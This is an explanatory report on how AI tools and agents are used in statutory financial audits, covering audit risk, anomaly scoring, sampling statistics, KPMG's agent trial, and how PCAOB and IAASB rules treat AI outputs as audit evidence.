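# AI in statutory auditing, and what it implies for using AI to audit AI

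## What an audit promises and who checks the auditor

A company's management prepares its financial statements, a yearly account of what the company earned, what it owns and what it owes. Shareholders and lenders base decisions on these statements but cannot inspect the books themselves, and managers have reasons to want good numbers, since their pay and the company's next loan may depend on them. The usual remedy is an audit, in which an outside accounting firm examines the statements and the records behind them, then publishes an opinion on whether the statements are right in every respect that matters. A statutory audit is one that the law requires. Audits are one kind of assurance, a service in which an independent professional gives a conclusion, based on evidence, that makes someone else's statement more credible.

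The UK already exempts most small companies from statutory audit. *UK consultation considers wider audit exemption for medium-sized firms* (Umesh, 2026) describes a government proposal to exempt medium-sized companies with turnover of up to £54 million. Those companies could still choose to have an audit.

Companies now use AI to help prepare their accounts, and auditors use it to help check them. How much this matters depends on what an audit opinion promises and who checks the auditors.

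### What the opinion covers

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, states in its basic auditing standard, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022), that an audit exists to raise the confidence of the people who use the accounts. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules "in all material respects" and, under most sets of rules, whether they give a true and fair view. The opinion does not cover whether the company will survive or whether its managers run it well.

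A misstatement is a gap between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. It is material if, alone or combined with other misstatements, it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Materiality depends on the nature of a misstatement as well as its size, so a modest undisclosed payment to a director's relative may matter more than a larger error in stationery expenses. The auditor has no duty to find misstatements that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole.

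The standard requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. It gives several reasons for not requiring certainty. Many figures in the accounts are estimates with a range of defensible answers. Managers may withhold information, and the auditor has no power of search and need not be an expert in spotting forged documents. Readers also want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Most audit evidence, the information on which the auditor bases the opinion, is therefore "persuasive rather than conclusive".

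A material misstatement that comes to light after an audit does not by itself show that the auditor broke the standards. Compliance depends on whether the auditor did suitable work, gathered enough good evidence and wrote a report that fits that evidence. Under the standards, the limits of an audit do not justify settling for weak evidence, and cost or difficulty is no reason to skip a procedure that has no alternative. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must qualify the opinion or, where that is not enough, decline to give one or resign. Because a good audit requires sound procedures and evidence as well as the right conclusion, an AI tool's excellent record of right answers would not be enough to show that its audits were good.

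### One revenue figure and the people who check it

A hypothetical manufacturer reports revenue of £200 million for the year to December. Someone recorded £6 million of this as December sales, although the goods left the warehouse in January. The accounting rules put those sales in the next year, and £6 million is enough to change an investor's view of the company. Several groups of people are meant to keep this error from reaching the investor. They form an assurance chain, a sequence of checks in which each party relies on, or reviews, the work of the one before.

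A clerk at the company records each sale. The accounting system compares the invoice with the warehouse's dispatch note and holds back any invoice that does not match, and a finance manager reviews the December total. Management is responsible for the accounts and these controls. It must give the auditor all the relevant information it has and free access to staff. The audit does not relieve management of these responsibilities.

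An engagement partner leads the audit team and takes responsibility for the opinion. The team works out where revenue is most likely to be wrong, may test whether the matching control worked during the year, and compares a selection of sales from around the year end with the dispatch notes. The FRC standard requires professional scepticism throughout, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing the evidence critically. The team must also leave a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow, because everyone who checks the team's work relies largely on it.

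The **engagement quality reviewer** is a second senior auditor, from outside the team, who reviews the team's most important judgments before the firm issues the opinion. The reviewer would ask why the team chose the revenue tests it did and whether the results support the conclusion, but would not normally go back to the dispatch notes. The PCAOB, the main US audit regulator, has a separate standard for this review, AS 1220.

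The firm's quality management system is the set of policies and checks it uses to make sure that its audits meet the standards, covering such things as training, staffing and the approval of software. It applies to the firm's audits in general, not specifically to this company's revenue. Under the UK rules, an audit team may rely on the system unless it has information suggesting that it shouldn't. This is sensible because no team could re-test everything its firm provides, but it also means that a flaw in a firm-wide tool can affect every audit that uses it.

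An oversight board is a public body that inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Its inspectors pick some finished audits, read the files and question the teams. They might conclude, for example, that a team looked at too few sales from the last week of December. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) recently overhauled its enforcement procedure to widen the range of actions it can take over audit failings (Umesh, 2026, *FRC updates UK audit enforcement rules with wider resolution options*).

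A government body oversees the board but never sees the dispatch notes. In the US, this body is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. In the UK, it is a government department.

People higher up the chain see less of the warehouse and more of the paperwork about the link below them. In practice, if neither the company nor the audit team catches the £6 million, probably nobody will before investors read the accounts. Inspectors review only some audits, and only after the opinion is public. Oversight from higher up the chain works mostly by giving the people below a reason to be careful.

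### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Four bodies come up repeatedly in the debate over AI in auditing, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Body | Role in setting standards | Power over audit firms |
|---|---|---|
| International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) | Writes the International Standards on Auditing and standards for firms' quality management | None; national authorities decide whether to adopt its standards |
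| Financial Reporting Council (FRC) | Sets UK auditing and ethical standards, building on the IAASB's | Monitors audit quality, investigates and disciplines |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Writes standards for audits of companies under US securities law | Registers, inspects, investigates and disciplines |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Approves PCAOB standards | Oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget |

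The UK standards follow the international ones closely. The FRC's paragraph on reasonable assurance matches the one in IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the IAASB's own text, almost word for word. The US rules are separate but share most of the concepts.

Congress set up the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Lizarraga (2023), in *Robust Financial Reporting and Effective Gatekeepers*, recalled that the Act followed a series of frauds and accounting scandals and passed by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The board is a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC oversees it closely. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) approves the year's spending and calls for quarterly meetings, written updates and continued efforts by the board to find efficiencies.

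A recent change to the rules on technology shows the SEC's power over auditing standards. On 12 June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on how auditors use software to analyse electronic information. It filed them with the SEC eight days later. The SEC invited comments and received six letters, one from each of the four largest firms, one from a smaller firm and one from an industry body. Five of the six asked for more clarity on a passage about information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor. Several feared that it would force auditors to check every item, whatever the risk. The SEC replied in its *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024), dated 20 August, that the passage still allowed auditors to match their effort to the risk. It encouraged the PCAOB to publish guidance and approved the amendments. They apply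 to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so a rule adopted in mid-2024 mostly governs audits of 2026 accounts, and AI tools change a good deal in that time.

A larger change comes on 15 December 2026, when QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard for firms' quality management systems, takes effect. The board adopted it in 2024 and softened it in September 2026 after firms complained about cost. Ho reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the provisions dropped included the "external quality control function", which would have brought someone independent of the firm into the oversight of the largest firms' systems. The SEC approved the softer version on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The board's chair, Demetrios (Jim) Logothetis, wants to build future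 inspections around firms' quality systems (Journal of Accountancy, *PCAOB finalizes simplified quality control amendments*). If that happens, oversight of audits will depend more on firms' own checks, which also determine which AI tools their auditors may use.

After the collapses of the contractor Carillion and the retailer BHS, the UK government proposed replacing the FRC with a stronger regulator. XBRL International's *UK drops audit reform legislation* (2026) reported that the government has now dropped the bill. The FRC will remain, and the government still intends to put it on "a proper statutory footing" (quoted in Mondaq's *Audit reform*) when parliamentary time allows.

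### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work around audit risk: the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. (The opposite mistake, raising the alarm over accounts that are fine, does not count towards it.) The PCAOB's *AS 1101* and the UK standard divide it into the same parts:

- Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls.
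- Control risk is the risk that those controls will not prevent the misstatement or catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

Textbooks join them in a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor of the £200 million revenue figure wants audit risk of no more than 5%. December sales are easy to get wrong and tempting to inflate, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 100%, the most cautious value. Tests of the matching control suggest that it would stop about half of such misstatements, so control risk is 50%. Then

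5% = 100% × 50% × detection risk

and detection risk may be at most 10%. In a hundred companies like this one, all with the misstatement, the controls would stop it in 50. The auditor would have to catch it in 45 of the other 50, leaving five wrong opinions.

The first two risks belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can change detection risk by choosing different tests or doing more of them. If the matching control is useless, control risk rises to 100% and detection risk must fall to 5%, so the team has to do more testing. If the control lowers control risk to 20%, detection risk can rise to 25%. But the auditor may rely on a control only after testing it.

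The percentages are less precise than they look. Neither standard requires auditors to multiply them; both describe audit risk as "a function of" its parts. The FRC allows auditors to use a mathematical model and notes that some find one useful in planning, but it treats risk assessment as a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement. The model is probably best understood as a way to reason about how much checking is enough.

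Multiplying also assumes that later checks don't fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. The 10% has to hold for misstatements that the company's controls have already missed, and those may be the ones that are hard to see. If the sales director and the warehouse manager agree to backdate the dispatch notes, the accounting system finds a match, and so does an auditor who looks at the same notes. If the auditor misses half of what the controls missed, audit risk is 25%, five times the target. The FRC standard lists collusion both as a way around a company's controls and as a reason audit procedures may not work. Using similar AI models at several links of the chain could create the same kind of problem without anyone colluding.

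### Where AI comes in

Some of the AI in auditing is fairly old software that looks for unusual transactions. The newer tools mostly rely on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to read a contract, answer questions about it or draft a memo. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps with some autonomy. An agent asked to check December sales might pull the invoices, request the dispatch notes, compare the dates and write up the exceptions. A human in the loop is a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it is in use, such as an auditor who approves the agent's selection of invoices before the agent continues.

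For now, firms that use such tools are subject to the same international rules as other firms. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* announces a four-part series of guides on applying its existing quality management standards to AI tools. The guides add no new requirements, and the board does not expect to finish the series before July or August 2027.

*PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger. Even if Logothetis is right, someone has to decide which part AI can do, and on what evidence. It also remains to be settled what an auditor may rely on when AI did the work, and whether AI can check accounts that another model helped to prepare or check an AI system itself.

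## How auditors use AI to score transactions, choose samples and run whole audits

Auditors use AI to score ledger entries, read documents and draft conclusions. In 2026 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had a group of AI agents work through an entire audit as an experiment. Each use has its own typical failures, some of which are hard to see from the tool's output.

### Scoring every entry in the ledger

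A company's general ledger records all its transactions as journal entries, each of which changes at least two accounts. For example, a sale on credit adds the same sum to revenue and to the amount that customers owe. A mid-sized company may make a million entries a year, far more than an audit team can read. An anomaly detection tool gives each entry a risk score so that the team can start with the most unusual ones. KPMG's tool scans millions of entries and flags those that may interest auditors, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality*.

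The input is a copy of the ledger showing the date, amount, accounts, description and user for each entry. Before scoring anything, the team has to make sure the copy is complete, usually by checking that the entries add up to the year's change in each account. If someone has left out a subsidiary, the tool will score everything else without flagging the gap.

The simplest scores come from rules that auditors write themselves. An entry might get points if someone typed it in by hand, posted it on a Sunday or paired two accounts that rarely go together. Rules are easy to explain, but people who know them can easily get around them. For example, a manager who knows that the tool flags manual entries above £100,000 can post two of £60,000 instead.

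Statistical models compare an entry with the company's usual entries. If credit sales average £4,000 with a standard deviation of £2,000, a sale of £14,000 is five standard deviations above the average and gets a high score. Other tests check whether a group of entries follows Benford's law, because invented figures often don't. The law describes a pattern found in many naturally occurring sets of amounts, in which about 30% of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9.

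Machine learning can pick out entries whose features are each normal but unusual in combination. One common method, the isolation forest, chooses a field at random, such as the amount or the hour of posting, and splits the entries at a random value. It keeps splitting until an entry is on its own, then starts again with new random splits, often a hundred times or more. An ordinary sale takes many splits to separate because thousands of others resemble it, while a £480,000 sale that the finance director entered late on a Sunday takes only a few. The fewer splits an entry needs on average, the higher its score. Methods like this need no examples of past fraud, which is useful because auditors have few confirmed ones to train on.

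A high score means an entry is unlike the others, which can happen for many innocent reasons. For example, a company that buys a warehouse or settles a lawsuit will make unusual entries that may all be correct.

The opposite problem is more serious, because many misstatements look ordinary. In the example of the manufacturer that recorded £6 million of January sales in December, the invoices were for real customers at normal prices, and the system posted them in the usual way during a busy month, so nothing in the ledger sets them apart. An error that the company repeats all year may get even lower scores. If the accounting system wrongly books a full year of revenue on the first day of every maintenance contract, the model will treat that as normal. If a manager keeps an unpaid bill out of the books, there is no entry to score.

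### What a sample can show

The traditional way to deal with a large ledger is to test a sample. Suppose a team wants to know how often invoices disagree with their dispatch notes. It picks *n* invoices at random and checks each one. If 5% of all the invoices were wrong, each pick would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance of finding no errors at all would be 0.95ⁿ. The team wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

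0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The team needs 59 invoices. If all 59 are right, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in twenty. The size of the ledger hardly matters as long as the ledger is much larger than the sample. To allow for one error and still reach the same conclusion, the team needs 93 invoices.

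This works well for testing whether a control usually operates, but badly for finding rare misstatements. An error rate just under 5% would leave almost 50,000 wrong entries in a ledger of a million. If the ledger contains only 200 misstatements, a random sample of 59 entries has about a 1.2% chance of including any of them. The team would need to check about 15,000 entries to have a 95% chance.

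Auditors can do much better than this by choosing where to look. One method samples individual pounds instead of invoices, so larger invoices are more likely to be picked. The manufacturer's £6 million of early sales is 3% of its £200 million revenue, so 59 randomly chosen pounds have an 83% chance of including at least one from those sales. If the team knows December is the risky month, and December sales are £20 million, nine pounds chosen at random from that month have a 96% chance.

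So AI could improve an audit a good deal without testing anything, by helping the team work out that the risk lies in December. Cath Burnet, KPMG UK's head of audit, says AI is already helping with risk assessments (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*).

### A million entries, 200 misstatements

Scoring the whole ledger avoids sampling, but it can still miss misstatements and flag many correct entries. Suppose a tool scores the same 1,000,000 entries, 200 of them misstated, and it catches 90% of misstatements and wrongly flags 1% of correct entries. It flags 180 misstatements and misses 20. It also flags 9,998 of the 999,800 correct entries. The team gets a list of about 10,180 entries, of which roughly one in 57 is a real misstatement.

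That is still far better than chance, since the same number of entries picked at random would include about two misstatements. But if each entry takes 15 minutes to check, the whole list would take more than 2,500 hours, so most teams would raise the threshold for a flag. The second column of figures below shows possible results for a stricter setting that catches 60% of misstatements and wrongly flags 0.1% of correct entries.

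| | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatements flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Misstatements missed | 20 | 80 |
| Correct entries flagged | 9,998 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Hours to check every flag | about 2,540 | about 280 |

The stricter setting saves nearly 90% of the work but misses four times as many misstatements. A better tool would improve both numbers, but with any given tool the team has to accept more missed misstatements to save more work.

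The calculation also assumes a figure for the total number of misstatements, which no audit team knows. If the team checks its flags and finds 180 real cases, it can't tell from those alone whether the tool missed 20 or 2,000. The missed cases are the ones that look most like normal business, and they may include the largest. A single missed error of £6 million could make the audit opinion wrong, while twenty of £50 each would be harmless.

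### Why covering every item is not testing every item

Firms often present scoring as a form of testing. Burnet told reporters that "with AI we can test the complete [data] population" and compared the change to replacing a fishing net dipped into a river with one stretched across it. Horlin (2025) makes a similar case for PwC's Australian firm in *AI-native audit*, arguing that sampling may miss things, while AI agents can analyse and test entire data sets.

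I would separate two activities here.

A tool scores an entry by comparing it with other entries in the company's ledger. An auditor or a tool tests an entry by comparing it with evidence from outside the ledger, such as a dispatch note, a payment on a bank statement or a customer's confirmation. If a tool scores a million entries and the team follows up 1,000 of them, the team has tested only those 1,000.

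The only evidence that the remaining entries are correct is their low scores. Testing a random sample of them would add some evidence. If the team tested 59 of the roughly 990,000 unflagged entries and found no errors, it could rule out an error rate above 5%, but there could still be nearly 50,000 errors.

Software can test every item when the outside evidence is electronic. A tool could match each of the manufacturer's December invoices with the warehouse's dispatch records and find the £6 million in minutes. Burnet says that testing the whole population gives "quite a different level of assurance", which seems right for this kind of matching. But the result is only as reliable as the records. If someone has backdated the dispatch notes, a few delivery records that the auditor gets directly from the haulage company may be better evidence than a complete match against the manufacturer's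 own data.

### Reading documents and drafting conclusions

A lot of audit evidence is in documents. Deloitte uses AI to review board minutes and analyse complex contracts, according to Accountancy Age. A language model can take a folder of sales contracts and return a table of dates, prices and unusual terms, ideally with a link to the passage behind each one. Unusual terms can affect the accounts. For example, a clause that lets a customer return unsold goods may mean the company can't yet count the full sale as revenue.

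The model may invent a term, misread an amendment that overrides the original contract or miss a clause. An auditor can catch an invented term quickly by following the link. A missed clause is harder to catch because it has no entry in the table to check, and the auditor may find it only by reading the contract.

Estimates are harder still. Suppose customers owe the manufacturer £20 million and management expects 2% of it to go unpaid. A model can usefully compare this with past losses, search for news of customers in trouble and draft questions for management. But nobody can look up the right figure, and a model can write a plausible case for 2% or for 5%. CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* points out that the wording of a question can also change a model's answer. In the same article, Shawn Panson, who leads the transformation of PwC's US audit practice, said the firm now sees fewer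 hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up.

Draft conclusions carry a similar risk, since a model can write a confident paragraph whether or not the evidence supports it. *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that an investigation in June 2026 found flaws in a large share of the references in a KPMG report on AI agents. The KPMG report was not audit work and offers little evidence of how often such errors get into audit files, but it does show that they can reach publication at a large audit firm.

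### Project Exponential

AI agents can combine all these tasks. In November 2026 KPMG described the first trial in which agents did this throughout the audit of a large UK company, an unnamed member of the FTSE 250 (the London-listed companies ranked roughly 101st to 350th by market value).

KPMG tested AI agents on the audit of a UK-listed FTSE 250 company in a trial called Project Exponential, which it ran alongside its conventional audit. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system in four months and operated it, according to Umesh (2026), in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*. The system used more than 100 agents across all phases of the audit. Staff set the agents' objectives and gave them information about the company and its previous audits. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps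 and drafted findings.

Kobie (2026) reports in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* that people also checked the work throughout and signed off on the results. The system kept a timestamped log of every interaction. According to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, KPMG did not use the trial to sign off the company's accounts, so the published opinion rested on the conventional audit.

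Burnet said the AI-based audit matched the normal one "in most cases", and that in some areas the agents went "so much deeper" than the human team and asked "better questions". But an auditor had to step in when one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. That task is central to an audit, since the opinion is largely about whether the accounts follow the rules. Someone noticed the failure in a closely watched trial, but a busy reviewer might miss it in routine use because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

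All of these results come from KPMG, which built the system, ran both audits and compared them. The trial is good evidence that agents can get through every phase of an audit with people directing them, at least for one company. KPMG also now has a list of places where the agents and the accountants disagreed, which is probably the trial's most valuable result.

Agreement between the two audits is weaker evidence. As far as anyone knows, most large companies' accounts contain no material misstatement. If 95 in 100 are clean, a system that approves every set of accounts will be right 95% of the time and will usually agree with a competent human team. The two audits may also agree because both missed the same thing, which is more likely when the agents start with information from previous audits by the same firm.

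Where the audits disagree, someone has to find out which was right. The claim of "better questions" would be stronger if KPMG could show that the answers led to a correction in the accounts or exposed a control that didn't work. A more direct test would be to plant known errors in a copy of the company's records and count how many the agents and the accountants each find.

KPMG plans up to 20 more trials, on larger audits, before it considers wider use. If the agents made no serious mistake in 20 audits, KPMG could rule out a failure rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, by the same formula that gives the sample of 59. It would need 59 such audits to rule out a rate above 5%. These figures assume that the trial companies are typical, and they may not be. Burnet said that few companies have clean enough data for large-scale use of AI, and that the technology can't yet handle thousands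 of audits.

Burnet, who does not expect AI ever to run an audit, also said the trial had strengthened the firm's view that people are essential. The FRC warned that firms could compromise their independence if they used the AI's findings to advise the companies they audit.

### What the large firms have deployed

Project Exponential goes further than the tools most audit teams use day to day, but the other large firms are moving in the same direction. EY (2026) announced in April that it was putting a network of agents into EY Canvas, the platform its 130,000 audit and assurance staff use for 160,000 audits. At first the agents mainly assigned tasks, requested information, drafted review notes, summarised files and searched guidance, according to Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*. EY expected them to start comparing documents with external evidence and drafting standard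 working papers later in the year. It aims to support every audit activity by 2028.

EY Canvas processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, or nearly 9 million per audit on average. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those lines would produce almost 9,000 false flags in an average audit. EY's announcement describes "extensive and successful testing" but gives no error rates.

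Deloitte launched its own network of agents in June, inside its Omnia platform, which serves nearly 85,000 staff (Deloitte, 2026). The agents look for risk factors, extract data, analyse evidence, draft documentation and develop preliminary conclusions for people to review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia* (2026). This is a bigger change than automating requests for information, because reviewers start from a draft conclusion instead of the evidence.

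Panson expected AI tools to cover every stage of PwC's audits by 2026, according to Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year*. In Australia, some clients joined a global pilot of the firm's new $1 billion platform, and Horlin promised every audit client the full version by 2028. The dates may be compatible, since a firm can have a tool for each stage well before every team uses all of them. Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, told the *Financial Times* that the firm has also run AI audits in parallel with conventional ones.

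KPMG planned to pilot "orchestration agents", which choose other agents for a task, start them and oversee their work. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported in April that the firm would use them in auditing revenue and physical assets such as warehouses. These agents would do some of the supervision that a senior auditor otherwise does.

### Whether audits get better

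The best-known evidence on audit quality predates all of these agents. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, used more than 310,000 résumés to measure how heavily the 36 largest US audit firms had invested in AI staff. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with slightly lower audit fees and a 5% lower likelihood of a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

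The study is encouraging, but it measured the hiring of AI specialists, not the use of a particular tool on a particular audit. Firms that hired more specialists may have improved in other ways too. The study also covers an earlier generation of technology, mostly tools that score transactions, so it isn't evidence of how well a language model drafts conclusions.

Firms could produce more direct evidence, but the FRC found in 2025 that the six largest UK firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. Outside researchers have to wait for restatements, which often come a year or more after the audit. Errors in audits that used AI agents in 2026 may not be discovered until 2027 or later.

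Researchers will also need many audits to detect even a substantial improvement. Suppose a new tool cuts the share of audited accounts that later need restating from 4% to 3%. A simple comparison would need about 5,300 audits with the tool and 5,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. KPMG's 20 trials are too few for such a comparison, which is another reason to plant known errors.

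Restatements are an imperfect measure because they count only the errors that someone eventually finds. A better tool might raise the number at first by exposing mistakes from earlier years. A worse tool might lower it, because if it missed an error in the 2026 accounts, it may well miss the error again when checking the 2027 accounts, and the company would not know to restate them.

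## When an AI output counts as audit evidence

Although it may take years to learn whether AI makes audits better, an audit team has to decide before it signs the opinion whether it can rely on a tool's output. Under auditing standards, this is a question about evidence, and a language model's summary mostly has to meet the same tests as a bank letter or a dispatch note.

### How much evidence, and how good

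An auditor needs evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) explain that sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence and appropriateness its quality. Appropriate evidence must be reliable and relevant to the point in question. More evidence can't make up for poor quality. For example, extra copies of a forged invoice don't make it more reliable.

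AI tools make the quantity of evidence hard to judge because they produce so much output with so little effort. Suppose the manufacturer's £200 million revenue comes from 400 contracts worth £500,000 each. Some contracts let the customer return unsold goods, so the company may have recorded those sales too early. A language model reads all 400 and correctly finds such a clause in 36. If the model catches 90% of these clauses, there are about 40 in total and it missed four, worth £2 million. If it catches 60%, there are about 60 and it missed 24, worth £12 million. The audit team sees the same list of 36 in both cases, but a £12 million error could be material.

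The team can learn more by reading some of the 364 contracts in which the model found nothing. If it picks 80 at random and none has the clause, it can be 95% confident that the model missed fewer than 12 contracts, or less than £6 million of sales. Including the 36 the model flagged, people then read 116 contracts instead of 400. Much of the assurance about the 284 unread contracts comes from the 80 that someone read. Running the same model again would add less, since it would probably miss many of the same clauses.

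The relevance of an AI output depends on the design and timing of the audit procedure. An anomaly score helps the team decide where to look, but it is weak evidence that a particular sale took place before the year end. A scan of the ledger in November provides no evidence about December's sales.

The reliability of audit evidence depends on its nature and source and on how the auditor got it, including whether the company supplied it and whether the company's controls over it work. A model's summary of a contract can be no more reliable than the contract, and the model may add mistakes. Auditors have long experience of judging whether to trust a bank more than a sales director, but much less experience of estimating how often a particular model misreads a contract amendment. That error rate may also change when the vendor updates the model.

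### Input, output and conclusion

The profession has argued for some time about what a tool contributes to an audit. *Audit Evidence* (2019), a paper from an IAASB working group, noted confusion over whether some tools are themselves audit procedures or only provide information for the auditor to examine.

It helps to separate the tool's input, its output and the auditor's conclusion. In a check of December sales, the input is the invoices and dispatch records, the output is a list of those that don't match, and the conclusion is that revenue is or isn't materially misstated.

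The records, the tool's comparison and the auditor's judgment can each be wrong when the other two look fine. If the dispatch records are backdated, even a perfect comparison finds no mismatches. If the records are genuine but the tool reads dates in the American order, a dispatch on 12/01 becomes 1 December instead of 12 January, and a January sale passes as a December one. Even with good records and a correct list of mismatches, the auditor may too easily accept the sales director's explanation that they are all late paperwork.

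With older software, a person usually loaded the data and wrote the conclusion, so collecting records, comparing them and drawing a conclusion remained separate steps. An AI agent can do all three in one run. A reviewer who receives only the conclusion has to separate the steps before judging whether the evidence supports it.

### The US amendments for 2026 audits

The PCAOB began researching auditors' use of data and technology in 2017. In June 2023 it proposed amendments to AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence, and AS 2301, its standard on how auditors respond to the risks they have identified. It adopted the amendments a year later, and for most companies they first apply to audits of the 2026 accounts.

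The amendments concern "technology-assisted analysis", which means analysing electronic information with software. The PCAOB found that auditors used such analysis mainly to assess risk, but increasingly to test the figures themselves, mostly in areas such as revenue, inventory and journal entries. The old rules covered how to plan and evaluate a sample in a test of details, the term in US standards for checking individual items against evidence. They included no specific instructions for items that stood out when a tool analysed the whole population.

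Suppose a tool compares 10,000 December invoices with dispatch records and lists 300 that don't match. Under the amended AS 2301, the team has to work out whether those items, individually or together, point to misstatements or to weaknesses in the company's controls. The team can't dismiss them as noise just because there are so many, and asking management about them and recording the answer isn't enough.

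This duty applies to tests of details, so it matters how the team classifies its work. If the team uses an anomaly score only to plan the audit, it can raise the threshold and look at fewer entries, as long as it still responds properly to the risks. If it wants to count the analysis as a test of the sales, it has to resolve the items the analysis flagged.

A team may want to use a single run of the tool both to identify risks and to test transactions. The amendments allow this if the procedure achieves each objective. Scoring every sale may show that one warehouse is risky. To test whether the sales from that warehouse took place, the team also needs evidence such as delivery records, detailed enough for the question. Monthly totals, for example, can't show whether a sale happened on 30 December or 2 January.

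The third change covers information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor in electronic form, such as a customer's order or a file of bank transactions. Evidence from outside the company is usually more reliable, but the company could have altered it before passing it on. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must then test either whether the company changed it or whether the controls that should prevent improper changes work. This requirement worried several firms when the SEC asked for comments. It seems more useful now that anyone can produce a convincing fake order in seconds, although it won't help if a dishonest customer sent the fake.

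The PCAOB stated that the amendments do not address "specific matters relating to other technology applications", and gave AI as an example. They also do not cover how a firm decides that a tool is fit for use, which is a matter for quality management standards such as the new QC 1000. The amendments still apply to AI tools, so if a language model does the matching, the team has to follow up the mismatches and check the reliability of the records. But they do not cover problems more specific to AI, such as a model that invents a contract term or gives a different answer on a second run.

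### The IAASB's proposals

The IAASB consulted on a new evidence standard in 2022, then paused the project to widen it. In June 2026 it unanimously approved drafts of three revised standards, which it published in August (IAASB, 2026). They are ISA 330 on responding to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, in which auditors compare figures with the values they would expect.

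The drafts change the definition of audit evidence so that information would become evidence only after someone has applied audit procedures to it. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) describes the change in detail. It was published by the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), which is consulting on adopting the drafts. Under this definition, a model's list of return clauses would start out as information. It could become evidence once the team had, for example, traced the clauses to the contracts and read some of the contracts not on the list.

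This partly clears up the confusion of 2019, but agents make the boundary harder to draw. An agent that requests dispatch notes and compares their dates is arguably carrying out an audit procedure itself. Someone then has to decide whether its work was good enough, and the definition can't settle that.

For that, the draft ISA 500 has a framework for reliability. Auditors now have to consider whether information is relevant and reliable; under the draft they would have to evaluate it, taking account of its source and of five attributes. For the list of return clauses, the attributes would raise questions like these:

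| Attribute | Question about the list |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does each entry match the wording of the contract? |
| Completeness | Did the model receive every contract and find every clause? |
| Authenticity | Are the contracts genuine and unaltered? |
| Absence of bias | Did the company choose which contracts to hand over, or did the prompt steer the model towards an answer? |
| Credibility | Is the person who supplied the contracts competent and trustworthy? |

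The AUASB stresses that the auditor decides which attributes matter for the purpose at hand, rather than treating them as a checklist. However, accuracy and completeness always matter when the company produced the information. The auditor would also have to obtain evidence that the information is reliable, by testing the controls over it or in some other way.

The requirements in the drafts name no particular technology. The drafts replace the phrase "automated tools and techniques" with "technological tools", partly because auditors found the old phrase unclear. According to the IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), some had asked whether it covered routine calculations in Excel. An appendix to the draft ISA 500 gives guidance on using tools, but the draft adds no documentation requirements of its own.

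Some of the other changes could matter as much for AI. Auditors must currently run some direct tests on every material balance, however low the risk. The draft ISA 330 drops that rule and lets auditors rely on tests of the company's controls alone in some lower-risk areas. An ordinary automated control works the same way until someone changes it, so an auditor who has tested it once and checked that nobody has altered it can expect it to keep working. A control that uses an AI model may be less consistent. The IAASB has drafted guidance on this and is asking for views.

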